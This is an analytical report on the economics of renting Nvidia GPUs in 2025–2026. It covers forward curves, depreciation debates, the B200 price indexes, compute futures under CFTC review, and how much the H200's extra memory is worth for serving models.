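Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, and its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200. Until late 2025, most of the industry expected Hopper rents to drop sharply as Blackwell chips arrived. Li recalled being asked in 2025 why anyone needed a price index for something that would only get cheaper.

There was a good argument for this view. The B200 has 2.3 times the H100's peak speed in BF16, so a customer who could use either chip should be willing to pay up to 2.3 times as much for it. In autumn 2025 the B200 rented for about $2.80 an hour, according to TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, which summarizes *Financial Times* reporting. At that rate an hour of H100 time was worth about $1.23, but even the cheapest one-year contracts cost more. For the two prices to match the chips' relative speeds, either the H100's price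 had to fall or the B200's had to rise.

The B200's rental price rose. In September 2026 it rented on Ornn for $6.75 an hour, 2.1 times the H100's $3.28, which is close to the ratio of their speeds. People who expected prices to scale with speed across generations were roughly right about that ratio, but they misjudged the price level because they assumed there would be enough Blackwell chips to meet demand.

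### The forward curve of November 2025

A forward curve estimates future rents in dollars. Silicon Data's curve for November 2025 implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 an hour in November 2026. The actual price was $7.21, 84% higher, and some other B200 indexes were even higher. A company that had budgeted for B200 time at $3.91 an hour could have bought only 54% of the hours it planned.

Such a curve starts from what customers pay today for contracts of different lengths. Carlos Salas (2026), in *Measuring AI Usage Supply-Demand*, distinguishes the spot rate, for renting now, and the term rate, for securing a chip over a fixed period, from the forward rate, the future rent that today's term rates imply. The calculation assumes that a customer pays the same in total for one long contract as for two short ones in succession. For contracts of one and two years, leaving out interest:

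2 × two-year rate = one-year rate + forward rate for the second year

If one-year contracts cost $2.35 an hour and two-year contracts cost $2.10, the two prices imply a forward rate for the second year of 2 × 2.10 − 2.35, or $1.85 an hour, even if nobody has predicted that price.

Small errors in contract prices cause large errors in the forward rate. The implied rent for the single month that starts a year from now is the cost of 13 months at the 13-month rate minus the cost of 12 months at the 12-month rate. If the two rates are about equal, a 1% error in the 13-month rate changes the result by about 13%. Contract prices are much less exact than that. In March 2026, the middle half of one-year H100 contracts fell within about 15% of the midpoint. Anyone drawing a monthly curve therefore has to smooth the data, and the result depends partly on the smoothing method.

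Bond traders keep forward rates consistent with term rates by borrowing for one period and lending for another whenever the two diverge. Traders can rarely do the same with GPU time. Nobody can store an hour of it for next year, and although some renters sublet parts of their clusters, a trader can't easily sell time on chips he doesn't have. A gap between the implied rent and the rent people expect can therefore last.

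In autumn 2025 that gap probably made the curve too low. Neoclouds wanted long commitments, which make it easier to borrow, and were competing to rent out their chips, so they had reason to discount longer contracts. In the formula above, a discount on the two-year rate lowers the forward rate by twice as much, even if everyone expects rents to stay level. By spring 2026 the bias may have reversed. SalesTechStar's *Silicon Data Unveils First GPU Forward Curve* describes long contracts that cost about as much per hour as on-demand rental, and sometimes more, because buyers wanted to be sure of getting chips. Such a premium raises the forward rate above the rent buyers expect.

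Silicon Data did not launch its curve publicly until April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026). The November 2025 curve must therefore have been either an unpublished version or a later calculation from older prices. Either way, few people outside the company could have acted on it at the time.

A curve based on bets about future prices is closer to a forecast, because traders who think a price is too low can buy. In July 2026 the exchange Kalshi introduced such a curve for the B200, H200 and A100, but not for the H100. Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* (2026) reports that Kalshi derives it from trades in its own weekly and monthly contracts on chip prices. Kalshi claimed that the curve has the accuracy of a prediction market, but this was untested at the time, and accuracy will depend on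 how much money people trade. Even in a busy market, prices can include a premium that buyers pay for protection against a rise.

### What a 38% rise does to a forecast

A 38% rise in the H100's rental price divides FLOP per dollar by 1.38. In Epoch AI's trend, FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, so the rise cancels about one year of hardware progress.

A forecaster who applied that trend in October 2025 would have expected a dollar to buy 14% more compute by March 2026. For a customer who kept renting H100s on one-year contracts, a dollar bought 28% less than in October, or 37% less than forecast.

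The effect on later years depends on whether the rise is a single step or the start of a trend, and five months is too short a period to estimate a trend. If rents for all chips stay 38% above the forecast level and hardware keeps improving at the old rate, compute per dollar will be 28% below the forecast every year, and the figure expected for 2030 will arrive in 2031. If rents kept rising at the same pace, one-year H100 contracts would cost more than $80 an hour by October 2030, which nobody would pay because a newer chip would do the work for less.

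Forecasts made before the price turned upward had the same problem. Extending the 21% annual decline forward from October 2025 would have given a rent of about $1.54 in March 2026, but the actual price was 53% higher.

The full 38% increase applies only to chip-hours whose price changed in those months. If a company had three-quarters of its chip-hours on older long contracts at the October rate, its average rent rose by less than 10%. It would pay the rest of the increase as those contracts end, if rents are still high. A forecast for a large AI company therefore needs its contract dates as well as the current rent, and companies disclose those dates for only some of their deals.

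### How long an H100 keeps its value

Higher rents for old chips have also changed the argument over how long companies should assume their chips will last, an assumption that affects reported profit. Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if its assumed life is four years, and half that if it is eight. Large cloud companies typically assume about six years. The investor Michael Burry argues that this is too long and estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

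Sceptics cited falling rents in 2025, but one of their calculations used the price of an eight-chip server as the price of a single chip. According to the calculation, which TrendForce repeated from the *Financial Times*, an A100 bought for $199,000 in 2020 had to earn about $4 an hour for five years to pay for itself, while the average A100 was renting for $1.65. Nvidia's server with eight A100s launched at $199,000, which over five years comes to $4.54 an hour for the server, or $0.57 for each chip. At $1.65, an A100 earned almost three times the cost of its hardware, which left a reasonable amount for power, buildings and interest. The cheapest providers charged $0.40, which was too little to recover the hardware's original cost.

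Chips also rarely wear out within six years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts their physical life at seven to nine years and notes that Microsoft's cloud retired its V100s at eight. At Delta, an American research cluster, staff replaced A100s at a rate of 0.36% a year and H100s at 0.82%. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements among 608 chips in 146 days, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Even then, about five in six chips would last six years without replacement if the rate didn't rise with age, though 146 days is too short to tell whether it does. The often-cited failure rate of 9% a year for H100s comes from a training run at Meta and counts interruptions to the job, most of which a restart can fix.

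The economic limit comes sooner. An owner will keep a chip running as long as its rent covers the running costs. At the power price implied by Epoch AI's data-centre estimate, an H100 and its share of the server use about nine cents of electricity an hour, so the owner has little reason to switch it off when it rents for $2.35 an hour. But an owner who can't get more electricity might replace working H100s with GB200 racks, which do 1.4 to 1.8 times as much BF16 arithmetic per megawatt, based on the earlier estimates of how many chips a megawatt supports.

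The rents of 2026 are strong evidence against a three-year life for the H100. A chip that went into service in early 2023 was about three years old in March 2026. A three-year depreciation schedule would have valued it at zero by then, but it could still earn 77% of its original rent. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, also treats the rents of older chips as evidence against Burry's warning. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has gone further, describing the company's chips as durable, productive assets in high demand from renters.

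A six-year life is harder to confirm because the same chip would have to earn a worthwhile rent until 2029, and the high rents so far come from a shortage. After the 2023 shortage, rents fell for two and a half years. SemiAnalysis expected cloud companies to respond to rising rents by ordering more hardware, which makes chips scarcer at first but adds to supply when the orders arrive. Some H100 contracts now run through 2028, so the owners of those chips have at least a customer's promise to pay until then.

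SemiAnalysis' founder, Dylan Patel, argues that scarcity isn't the only reason old chips are valuable. According to Latent Space's *H100 prices are melting UP* (2026), he thinks an H100 is worth more than it was three years ago because better models and software get more useful work out of it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also says that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Patel may be right that the H100 does more useful work, but its rent is lower than it was three years ago. One-year contracts cost $3.05 in early 2023 and $2.35 in March 2026. Better software also raises the output of new chips. If new chips become plentiful, their rents should fall, and the H100's rent would have to fall too.

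*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) proposes judging a chip by what it earns when its first contract ends. The owner will accept any price that beats leaving the rack idle, and the customer won't pay more than it would cost them to produce the chip-hour themselves. The price can settle anywhere between those limits, so it depends on who is bargaining. Microsoft provided 67% of the neocloud CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and also competes with it, so a renewal between two such companies would be weak evidence of what an unconnected customer would pay.

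CoreWeave's lenders have accepted a six-year schedule with no resale value at the end. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* describes most banks as relying on a customer or guarantor with a strong credit rating. A lender with that protection could accept the schedule without believing that a five-year-old H100 will find a second customer.

Even if six years is the right life, equal yearly charges may not match what a chip earns. If rents fall by 21% a year, as they did up to October 2025, a chip earns two-thirds of its six-year income in the first three years, while its owner records only half of the cost. Profits then look too high at first and too low later. Zeoli makes this criticism of the hyperscalers' accounts, and it applies however long the chips last. Rajgopal adds that the fact that chips still work doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment earns enough.

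A chip's useful life has a large effect on forecasts of compute cost, as Epoch AI's data-centre figures for three and seven years show. It has a much smaller effect on the forecast number of chips in use while the industry is growing fast. If shipments double every year, 89% of the chips shipped over six years are shipped in the last three. Keeping the older chips in service therefore adds only about 13% to the number of chips, and a smaller percentage to total FLOP/s because the older chips are slower.

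## The B200's four prices: measuring a thin market

In early December 2026, four companies published prices for renting Nvidia's B200 for an hour. Ornn put it at $8.92, Platts at $8.24, Silicon Data at $7.21 and SemiAnalysis at $6.62. The highest price is 35% above the lowest, although all four are for the same chip and mainly for short rentals. The companies count different rentals and combine them in different ways.

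### How each company gets its price

Ornn uses completed rentals. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, describes Ornn's index as a measure of live-traded spot prices. A completed rental is good evidence because somebody paid the price. But Ornn can count only the deals it learns of, and when there are few, one large deal can move the average. An index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds, reported by EconoTimes, adjusts unusually large deviations, which can limit this effect. It also gives larger rentals more influence. Weighting by volume brings an index closer to the cost of the average hour but makes it depend more on the biggest customers.

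Platts, the part of S&P Global that publishes reference prices for oil and gas, issued its first GPU prices on 1 December. It publishes 16 a day, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). They cover four Nvidia chips, on-demand and interruptible rental, and two units, the GPU-hour and the million tokens. Platts calls these prices assessments. In commodity markets, an assessment is a price that a reporter judges from bids, offers and deals. The reporter can discount an odd quote, or estimate a price on a day with no deals. This suits a market with little trade, but outsiders can't recalculate the result, and the series is too new to have a trend to project.

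Silicon Data's $7.21 price covers on-demand agreements with providers other than the hyperscalers. A year earlier, its forward curve had put this price at $3.91. Excluding hyperscalers removes list prices that large customers seldom pay, but it also removes the largest sellers.

SemiAnalysis builds its B200 index only from posted prices, whereas its H100 index also includes a contract survey. Every hour it takes one price from each provider and averages them, giving hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. If a provider's price is missing, SemiAnalysis uses the last accepted one for a limited time. It rejects any price that jumps implausibly far at once. Both rules keep errors out, but they can delay a real change. B200 rents rose for much of 2026, so posted prices that were slow to change are probably one reason this index is the lowest. The extra weight on hyperscalers,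 whose list prices tend to be high, would have raised it.

The prices may also have been taken some days apart. Platts' price dates from 1 December at the earliest, while $7.21 was already Silicon Data's price for November. EconoTimes gives an implied B200 price of $9.52 for 28 November, higher than any of the four and up 4.7% in a week. At that pace, a week's difference in date would account for 35 or 40 cents of the $2.30 gap between the highest and lowest of the four.

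### How a price cut can raise an index

CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) sets out in full a draft method for averaging on-demand H100 prices from 15 providers every hour. Each advertised price counts equally, but no provider may start with more than 25% of the weight. If a new price is missing, the old one counts for up to 24 hours. A provider drops out if its average price moves by more than 33% at once or is more than 60% away from the median. It returns when its average price is within 30% of the median. If fewer than five providers remain, CF Benchmarks republishes the previous value.

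Suppose that under these rules nine providers charge $8 for a chip and a tenth charges $14. The tenth price is 75% above the median, so it doesn't count and the index is $8.00. If the tenth provider then cuts its price to $10, that price is close enough to the median to count, and the index rises to $8.20 even though the only price that changed went down.

The rules are reasonable, because a $14 price among nine $8 prices is often a mistake. SemiAnalysis also designs its index not to move just because sellers enter or leave. But any publisher has to decide which sellers to count, and there is no good answer in a shortage, because the cheapest sellers tend to sell out first. Dropping them raises the average even though nobody has raised a price, while keeping them means the average includes rates at which nobody can rent.

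### Why the visible market is thin

A market is thin if it has so few sellers or visible trades that a single deal or seller can move the quoted price. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in very large numbers, but few are available for short rentals, mainly because of how neoclouds pay for them. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang, Fong and five co-authors, 2026) explains that lenders want a long contract, usually five years, with a financially strong customer before they will finance a cluster. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis, which published the paper, knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those demanded the full rent in advance. Neoclouds and their customers negotiate privately and rarely publish the price.

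The short-term market gets the chips that are not on long contracts, so its supply is very sensitive to what contract customers do. If 90 of every 100 chips are on long contracts, ten are left for everyone else. If contract customers then take two more or hand two back, the short-term supply falls or rises by a fifth, even though the total number of chips hasn't changed.

Some customers also can't switch to long contracts when short-term rents rise. According to Nishball and colleagues, companies that serve models for others would rather go without the chips than sign for more than a year. Many start-ups want large clusters for a short time, until they can raise more money. These customers bid against one another for a small supply, and their bids set the prices that the indexes record.

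Posted B200 prices lag changes in the market, as H100 prices did, so two measures of the same market can move in opposite directions. GPU Markets' *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026) found that the listed B200 price at neoclouds fell from about $6.66 in mid-March 2026 to $5.88 in mid-April. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 index more than doubled over roughly the same weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95.

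GPU Markets attributes the fall in listed prices to demand moving into contracts. That would leave fewer customers for the listed chips, but it doesn't explain why the price of completed rentals doubled. The listed prices may have been too high. The gap between the two series shrank from more than $4 to less than $1, as it would if sellers advertising at $6.66 saw others closing deals at far less and lowered their prices in response. Tunguz connects the jumps in Ornn's index with releases of major AI models, but those releases were so frequent that almost any jump would have come near one.

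Even two measures of posted prices can differ widely. In April, GPU Markets' listed price was $5.88, while SemiAnalysis' index was $3.68. Listed prices can also hide differences between chips. Neoclouds advertised the B300, a Blackwell chip with more memory, within a few percent of the B200's price, but computedesk (2026) found in *What does a B300 cost?* that the gap was wider in larger, privately negotiated deals. AMD's chips have an even thinner market, with far fewer companies renting them out.

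### Prices by length of contract

Cloud companies tell their investors enough to work out some long-contract prices. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected these prices in dollars per megawatt per year, because companies disclose a deal's power capacity more often than its number of chips. The last column below converts them at 550 Blackwell chips per megawatt, a rough figure for GB200 racks that ignores all other power use.

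| Commitment | Deal | $ millions per megawatt-year | Approximate dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | about 40 | 8.30 |
| 3 years | IREN, recent contracts | more than 20 | more than 4.15 |
| 5 years | IREN to Nvidia | 18.2–18.7 | 3.80–3.90 |
| 5 years or more | Nscale, average | 13.45 | 2.80 |
| 5 years | IREN to Microsoft | 9.7 | 2.00 |

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure brings in $40 billion a year. That figure matches the price of commitments lasting a few months. The five-year contracts bring in between a quarter and just under half of that amount.

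These deals differ in more than contract length. Microsoft's contract with IREN dates from November 2025, before rents rose, while CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July 2026. The chips and the customers' credit ratings differ too. Most of the per-megawatt rates count only the power for computing equipment, but Huang's gigawatt includes cooling and the rest of the site, and CoreWeave doesn't say which measure it uses. Some deals also don't fit the pattern. CoreWeave renewed some old A100s for three years on terms typical of a one-year contract. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google both allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period, yet Anthropic pays about $5.27 per GPU-hour and Google $11.46.

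Comparing prices for one chip at one date avoids most of these problems. Nishball and colleagues put the July 2026 price of the GB300, Nvidia's rack-mounted B300, at $6.75 an hour for a one-year rental and about $4.00 for a six-year rental at a fixed price, which is 41% lower.

Sellers accept less partly because a long contract with a creditworthy customer lets them borrow more cheaply. IREN pays about 7.1% on its loans for the Microsoft contract and 9.0% on loans for customers with weaker credit. But a six-year price also covers years when the chip will be old. If one-year rents started at $6.75 and fell by 22% a year, six one-year rentals in a row would average $4.00. H100 rents fell at almost the same rate, 21% a year, until October 2025. The six-year price may therefore mostly reflect expected falls in rent, with little real discount.

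Nvidia is trying to increase the supply of short rentals. Under the scheme that Nishball and colleagues describe, Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's chips at agreed prices for six years if nobody else will, so the neocloud can borrow without a five-year customer. In return, Nvidia takes a share of any rent above the guaranteed price. In their example, customers pay $6.75 an hour, the guarantee is $3.68 and Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23. If the scheme grows, short-term rents could fall towards long-term ones even if the scheme doesn't increase the industry's total number of chips.

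### What $10 billion buys

Anthropic spent roughly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows how much B200 time $10 billion would buy at each of the four prices, and how much BF16 arithmetic the chips would do at 40% utilisation.

| Index | Dollars per GPU-hour | B200-years | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn | 8.92 | 128,000 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| Platts | 8.24 | 139,000 | 3.9 × 10^27 |
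| Silicon Data | 7.21 | 158,000 | 4.5 × 10^27 |
| SemiAnalysis | 6.62 | 172,000 | 4.9 × 10^27 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is 44,000 B200-years, enough for about a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

A customer with $10 billion probably couldn't spend it all at any of these prices, because looking for more than 100,000 B200s on the short-term market would drive up rents long before the customer found them. Customers of that size sign long contracts, and at $4.00 an hour, $10 billion rents 285,000 chip-years of the GB300. A forecaster who divided a large company's spending by Ornn's price would therefore estimate less than half the number of chips the company could have rented on six-year contracts. Choosing the wrong contract length causes a larger error than choosing the wrong index. For a start-up that rents by the month, one of the four indexes is the right kind of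 price.

The gap between indexes matters less for growth rates than for price levels. Ornn's price was 35% above SemiAnalysis' in both April ($4.95 against $3.68) and December, and both indexes rose by 80% in between. The close match is partly luck, since Ornn's index had just doubled in six weeks and a slightly different starting date would have given another result. Still, using one index throughout avoids the worst mistake. Combining SemiAnalysis' April price with Ornn's December price would give a rise of 142% instead of 80%.

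### The softening of November 2026

The shortage showed several signs of easing in the last weeks of November. SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to other AI companies, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12 (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate.

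The Information described unsold servers, and its article *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said some start-ups were also quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. A new US rule barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in Southeast Asia, which should free some of those chips for other customers.

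SemiAnalysis told its clients that it was starting to see signs of "a broader pricing cooldown". By late November, Ornn's index for the B300 was 24% below its mid-October level. Its H200 index had fallen by 16% since early November and its B200 index by about 9%.

Index providers saw no lasting fall in demand, and some prices support that view. Parekh also reports that B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August, so the fall had reversed less than a quarter of the earlier rise. EconoTimes' implied prices for the B200, H100 and H200 all rose in the week to 28 November. SpaceX's new price for small clusters was still above all four indexes and close to the $11.46 that Google pays. The cut of up to 35% seems to have removed a premium that small customers were paying, so it is weaker evidence of a falling market than its size suggests.

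The other events could also lower rents without any fall in the use of compute. Someone else will probably run the H200s that Anthropic gave up, and Anthropic may have wanted newer chips. The US rule changes who can use certain chips but not how many exist. In a thin market, either event could move prices a lot. Unsold servers and unwanted leases are better evidence of weak demand, because those chips may be idle, but brokers' accounts don't show how many there are.

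Long contracts would show more clearly whether demand is weakening, since they cover most of the capacity. If it were, cloud companies would sign fewer five-year deals or accept lower prices for them, but outsiders usually learn of that only when companies publish their accounts. Rents could also fall in 2027 while demand is still growing, if supply grows faster. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise 43%, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and many of the new chips will be faster.

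### Futures on chip rents

A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. In August 2026, CME Group announced futures on H100 and B200 rents, to trade on its NYMEX exchange. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* reports that the contracts would use Silicon Data's on-demand indexes. When a contract ends, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the index, and nobody delivers any chip time. If a customer had agreed on $7.21 an hour and the index ended at $9.00, the customer would receive $1.79 for each hour covered, which would offset the higher rent.

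The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, has doubts about the prices behind these contracts. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which opaque private deals set most prices and dominant companies may have considerable power over them. The agency's preliminary view is that compute may not yet be uniform, standardised or liquid enough to support a mature futures market.

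US law allows an exchange to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The CFTC asks how to stop a cloud company from moving an index by changing its posted rate, or by moving chips to or from a marketplace that the index counts. Suppose a company has a 10% weight in an index and holds futures on 50 million GPU-hours, about 5,700 chips for a year. Raising its posted rate by $1 lifts the index by 10 cents and earns the company $5 million on the futures. If nearly all its chips are on long contracts, hardly anyone pays the posted rate, so the increase costs the company very little.

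An exchange also has to watch for manipulation. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) notes that this would be difficult when deals are private and a few providers hold much of the capacity. Posted rates would have less effect on an index of completed rentals, but a few arranged deals could still distort it. Ornn, whose index the exchange company ICE plans to use for rival futures, also runs a marketplace for GPU capacity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The CFTC asks about such overlap between those who supply or trade compute and those who can influence its reference price.

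CME had planned to start trading on 5 October. On 21 September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). Srinivasan (2026) reports in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the CFTC's request for comment had drawn more than 100 responses by late October.

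Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already complained in August about a long review while Kalshi offered a similar product. Silicon Data's Carmen Li called the extra scrutiny normal for a new kind of market. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said that America can't win the AI race without such a market, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026).

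Actively traded futures would give forecasters a public price for next year's chip time, which would be better than a curve inferred from private contracts. Compute can't be stored, but that need not prevent futures trading, since electricity has futures markets and can't be stored in large quantities either.

Futures would do less to improve the measurement of today's rents. They pay out according to an index, so traders have to predict that index, including any errors in it. If the CME and ICE contracts had both expired in early December, one would have settled at $7.21 per B200-hour and the other at $8.92. Neither contract would be a good hedge for a company on five-year contracts, because its rent may stay the same while the short-term price changes.

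Futures trading could help indirectly, because traders with money at stake would have a reason to check how an index works, and the CFTC could require exchanges to obtain the data behind it. But the CFTC also asks whether cloud companies would change their posted rates or disclose less about their capacity once futures depended on those rates. Either change could make the indexes less accurate.

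## H100 and H200: what extra memory is worth

Even with an exact price for a chip-hour, a forecaster has to estimate how much work the chip does in that hour, which depends on more than peak FLOP/s. Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 nearly isolates the effect of memory. Both reach 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, but the H200 has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and reads it at 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35.

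Customers pay more for the H200 than for the H100, and a forecast based only on FLOP can't explain the difference. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?*, a guide from a seller, recommends the H200 for long documents and for serving many users, jobs where memory tends to run out first.

### What fills a chip's memory

The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually take up the most memory. At 8 bits each, 70 billion weights occupy 70 GB, however many users the chip serves. The software also needs a few gigabytes for intermediate results.

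The rest goes to the key-value cache, which holds the context of each conversation. For every token it reads or writes, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the model consults when it produces later tokens. Storing them saves the chip from reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, but the cache grows as the conversation does:

Cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

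The first factor of 2 is there because the cache stores both a key and a value. A head is one of several parallel units that compare tokens within a layer, and the head size is the number of entries in each key or value. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. With a 16-bit cache, which uses 2 bytes per entry, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB.

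With 70 GB of weights loaded, an H100 has 10 GB left, enough for about 30,000 tokens, and an H200 has 71 GB left, enough for about 217,000. The H200 has 1.76 times the total memory but about seven times the free memory, because the weights take up 70 GB on either chip.

The factor of seven is specific to a model that nearly fills the H100's memory. If the operator sets aside a tenth of each chip's memory for working space, the H100 has room for 6,000 tokens and the H200 for 174,000, or 28 times as many. With an 8-billion-parameter model and no reserve, the H200 has room for only 1.8 times as many tokens as the H100.

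### From headroom to cheaper tokens

To produce one token, the chip has to read all the weights from memory. A single reading can serve many users, so operators process requests in batches. The chip also reads each user's cache, which gives a minimum time for each step:

Time per step = (weights + all users' caches) ÷ memory bandwidth

Suppose every user has a context of 4,000 tokens, which takes 1.3 GB. The H100 can hold seven users and reads 79 GB per step in 24 milliseconds, so it produces at most about 300 tokens per second. The H200 can hold 54 users and reads 141 GB per step in 29 milliseconds, for about 1,840 tokens per second. Total output is six times as high, but each user gets 34 tokens per second instead of 42.

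The H200 has more memory and more bandwidth than the H100, so comparing the real chips can't separate the two effects, but the formula can. In this example, an H100 with 141 GB of memory and unchanged bandwidth would produce 4.3 times as many tokens as a standard H100, while one with 80 GB and the H200's bandwidth would produce 1.4 times as many.

Extra capacity lowers the cost per token only if the operator has enough requests to fill it. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) describes a company that paid $13,200 a month for its chips, twice its bill for Anthropic's Claude, and still couldn't beat DeepSeek's list price. One likely reason is that a single company can't keep as many requests in progress as DeepSeek can.

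### Where the gain stops

Larger batches bring diminishing returns because every user adds a cache to read. The H200 can read at most about 3,700 caches per second when each holds 4,000 tokens, so even unlimited memory would only double its output.

With short contexts, arithmetic becomes the limit. Each token takes about two FLOP per weight, or 140 billion FLOP. At 500 tokens per user, the H200 could hold the contexts of 433 users, and computing one token for each would take 31 milliseconds at the chip's 8-bit peak, slightly longer than reading the memory. Arithmetic also limits how fast the chip can process a prompt, since the chip handles many prompt tokens at once.

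Linking chips removes much of the H200's advantage, because two linked chips can share one copy of the weights. The table applies the formula to 4,000-token contexts, using Ornn's September prices of $3.28 for the H100 and $4.56 for the H200. It leaves out the time that linked chips spend communicating.

| Setup | Users at once | Maximum tokens per second | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
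| One H100 | 7 | 300 | 3.08 |
| One H200 | 54 | 1,840 | 0.69 |
| Two H100s | 68 | 2,860 | 0.64 |
| Two H200s | 161 | 5,500 | 0.46 |

Adding a second H100 cuts the cost per token by almost 80%. One H200 produces six times as much output as one H100, but a pair of H200s produces only 1.9 times as much as a pair of H100s. A forecaster who compares single chips would therefore greatly overestimate what the extra memory is worth to an operator who can link chips together.

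Measured gains are much closer to the result for pairs. In its H200 data sheet, Nvidia claims 1.9 times the H100's output on Llama 2 70B. The test used one chip of each kind, with prompts of about 2,000 tokens and answers of 128 tokens. The H100 ran batches of eight requests and the H200 batches of 32. Sixteen requests of that length would need 11 GB of cache, more than the H100 had left. Most of the computation went to processing prompts, which limited the gain. If the chips process prompts at half their peak speed, the arithmetic above gives a ratio of about 1.8.

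In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Nvidia's server with eight H200s produced about 31,700 tokens per second on the same model in 2024. That was 45% more than its H100 server, but the H200s had a higher power limit, and at equal power the gain was about 28%. The benchmark favours the H100 because prompts and answers are at most 1,024 tokens each and the operator can spread the model over several of the server's eight chips.

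An H200 is worth roughly 1.3 to 1.9 H100s for serving models, and more when a single chip has to hold a large model. For training, it is worth closer to one H100, because developers spread large models over many chips anyway. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can still offer the best price-performance for training.

### The H200's premium over the H100

Renting an H200 cost over a third more than renting an H100 for much of 2026, and then the gap widened sharply. The May prices come from CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026), which sorts providers into three tiers.

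| Date in 2026 | Price source | H100 | H200 | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | CCIR, lowest-priced tier | $2.57 | $3.47 | 35% |
| 5 May | CCIR, middle tier | $3.29 | $4.54 | 38% |
| 5 May | CCIR, highest-priced tier | $6.88 | $7.91 | 15% |
| 7 September | Ornn | $3.28 | $4.56 | 39% |
| 28 November | EconoTimes | $2.95 | $6.88 | 133% |

The company that Downing describes paid about $4.50 per GPU-hour if its four chips ran all month, close to Ornn's September price. The November price is more surprising, because EconoTimes reports that the H200 rose 14.7% in one week while the H100 rose 2.1%. But SpaceX offered H200s at about $5, or 23% below the going rate. That implies a going rate of about $6.50, so the November price is probably roughly right.

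An H200 produces tokens more cheaply than an H100 if its percentage gain in output exceeds its percentage price premium. Measured gains ranged from 28% to 90%, so at September's 39% premium, which GPU was cheaper depended on the workload. At a 133% premium, the H200 was more expensive in every case measured. In late November, two H100s cost $5.90 an hour, less than one H200, and together had more memory, more bandwidth and twice the FLOP/s.

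Neither extra memory nor production costs can easily explain such a premium. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning an H200 costs a neocloud $1.59 an hour, only 3% more than an H100. Scarcity is a more likely explanation. The clusters in the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) contain more than 260,000 H100s but only about 100,000 H200s. Half of those H200s are at SpaceX's Colossus 1 site and are apparently the 50,000 chips whose lease Anthropic decided not to renew. If SpaceX rents them out at $5 an hour, the premium over November's H100 price would be about 70%.

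There are also fewer public prices to check. SemiAnalysis publishes composite indexes for the A100, H100 and B200, but none for the H200.

The B200 and B300 give a better measure of what memory capacity is worth, because they have the same bandwidth and peak BF16 throughput. The B300 has 49% more memory and rented for 14% more than the B200 on 28 November. The weekly changes that EconoTimes reports imply that the premium was 27% a week earlier. Part of the premium pays for the B300's faster FP4 arithmetic, so customers probably valued the extra memory at less than the full premium.

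### Did long-context models drive demand for Blackwell?

Tunguz (2026) linked the spring jump in B200 rents to model releases and gave memory as part of the reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, announced on 23 April, has a longer context window (the amount of text a model can process at once), which Tunguz argued needed memory headroom that only Blackwell chips provide. The B200's rental price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, when it was $1.80 more than the H200's. The gap had been as small as $0.28 the previous November.

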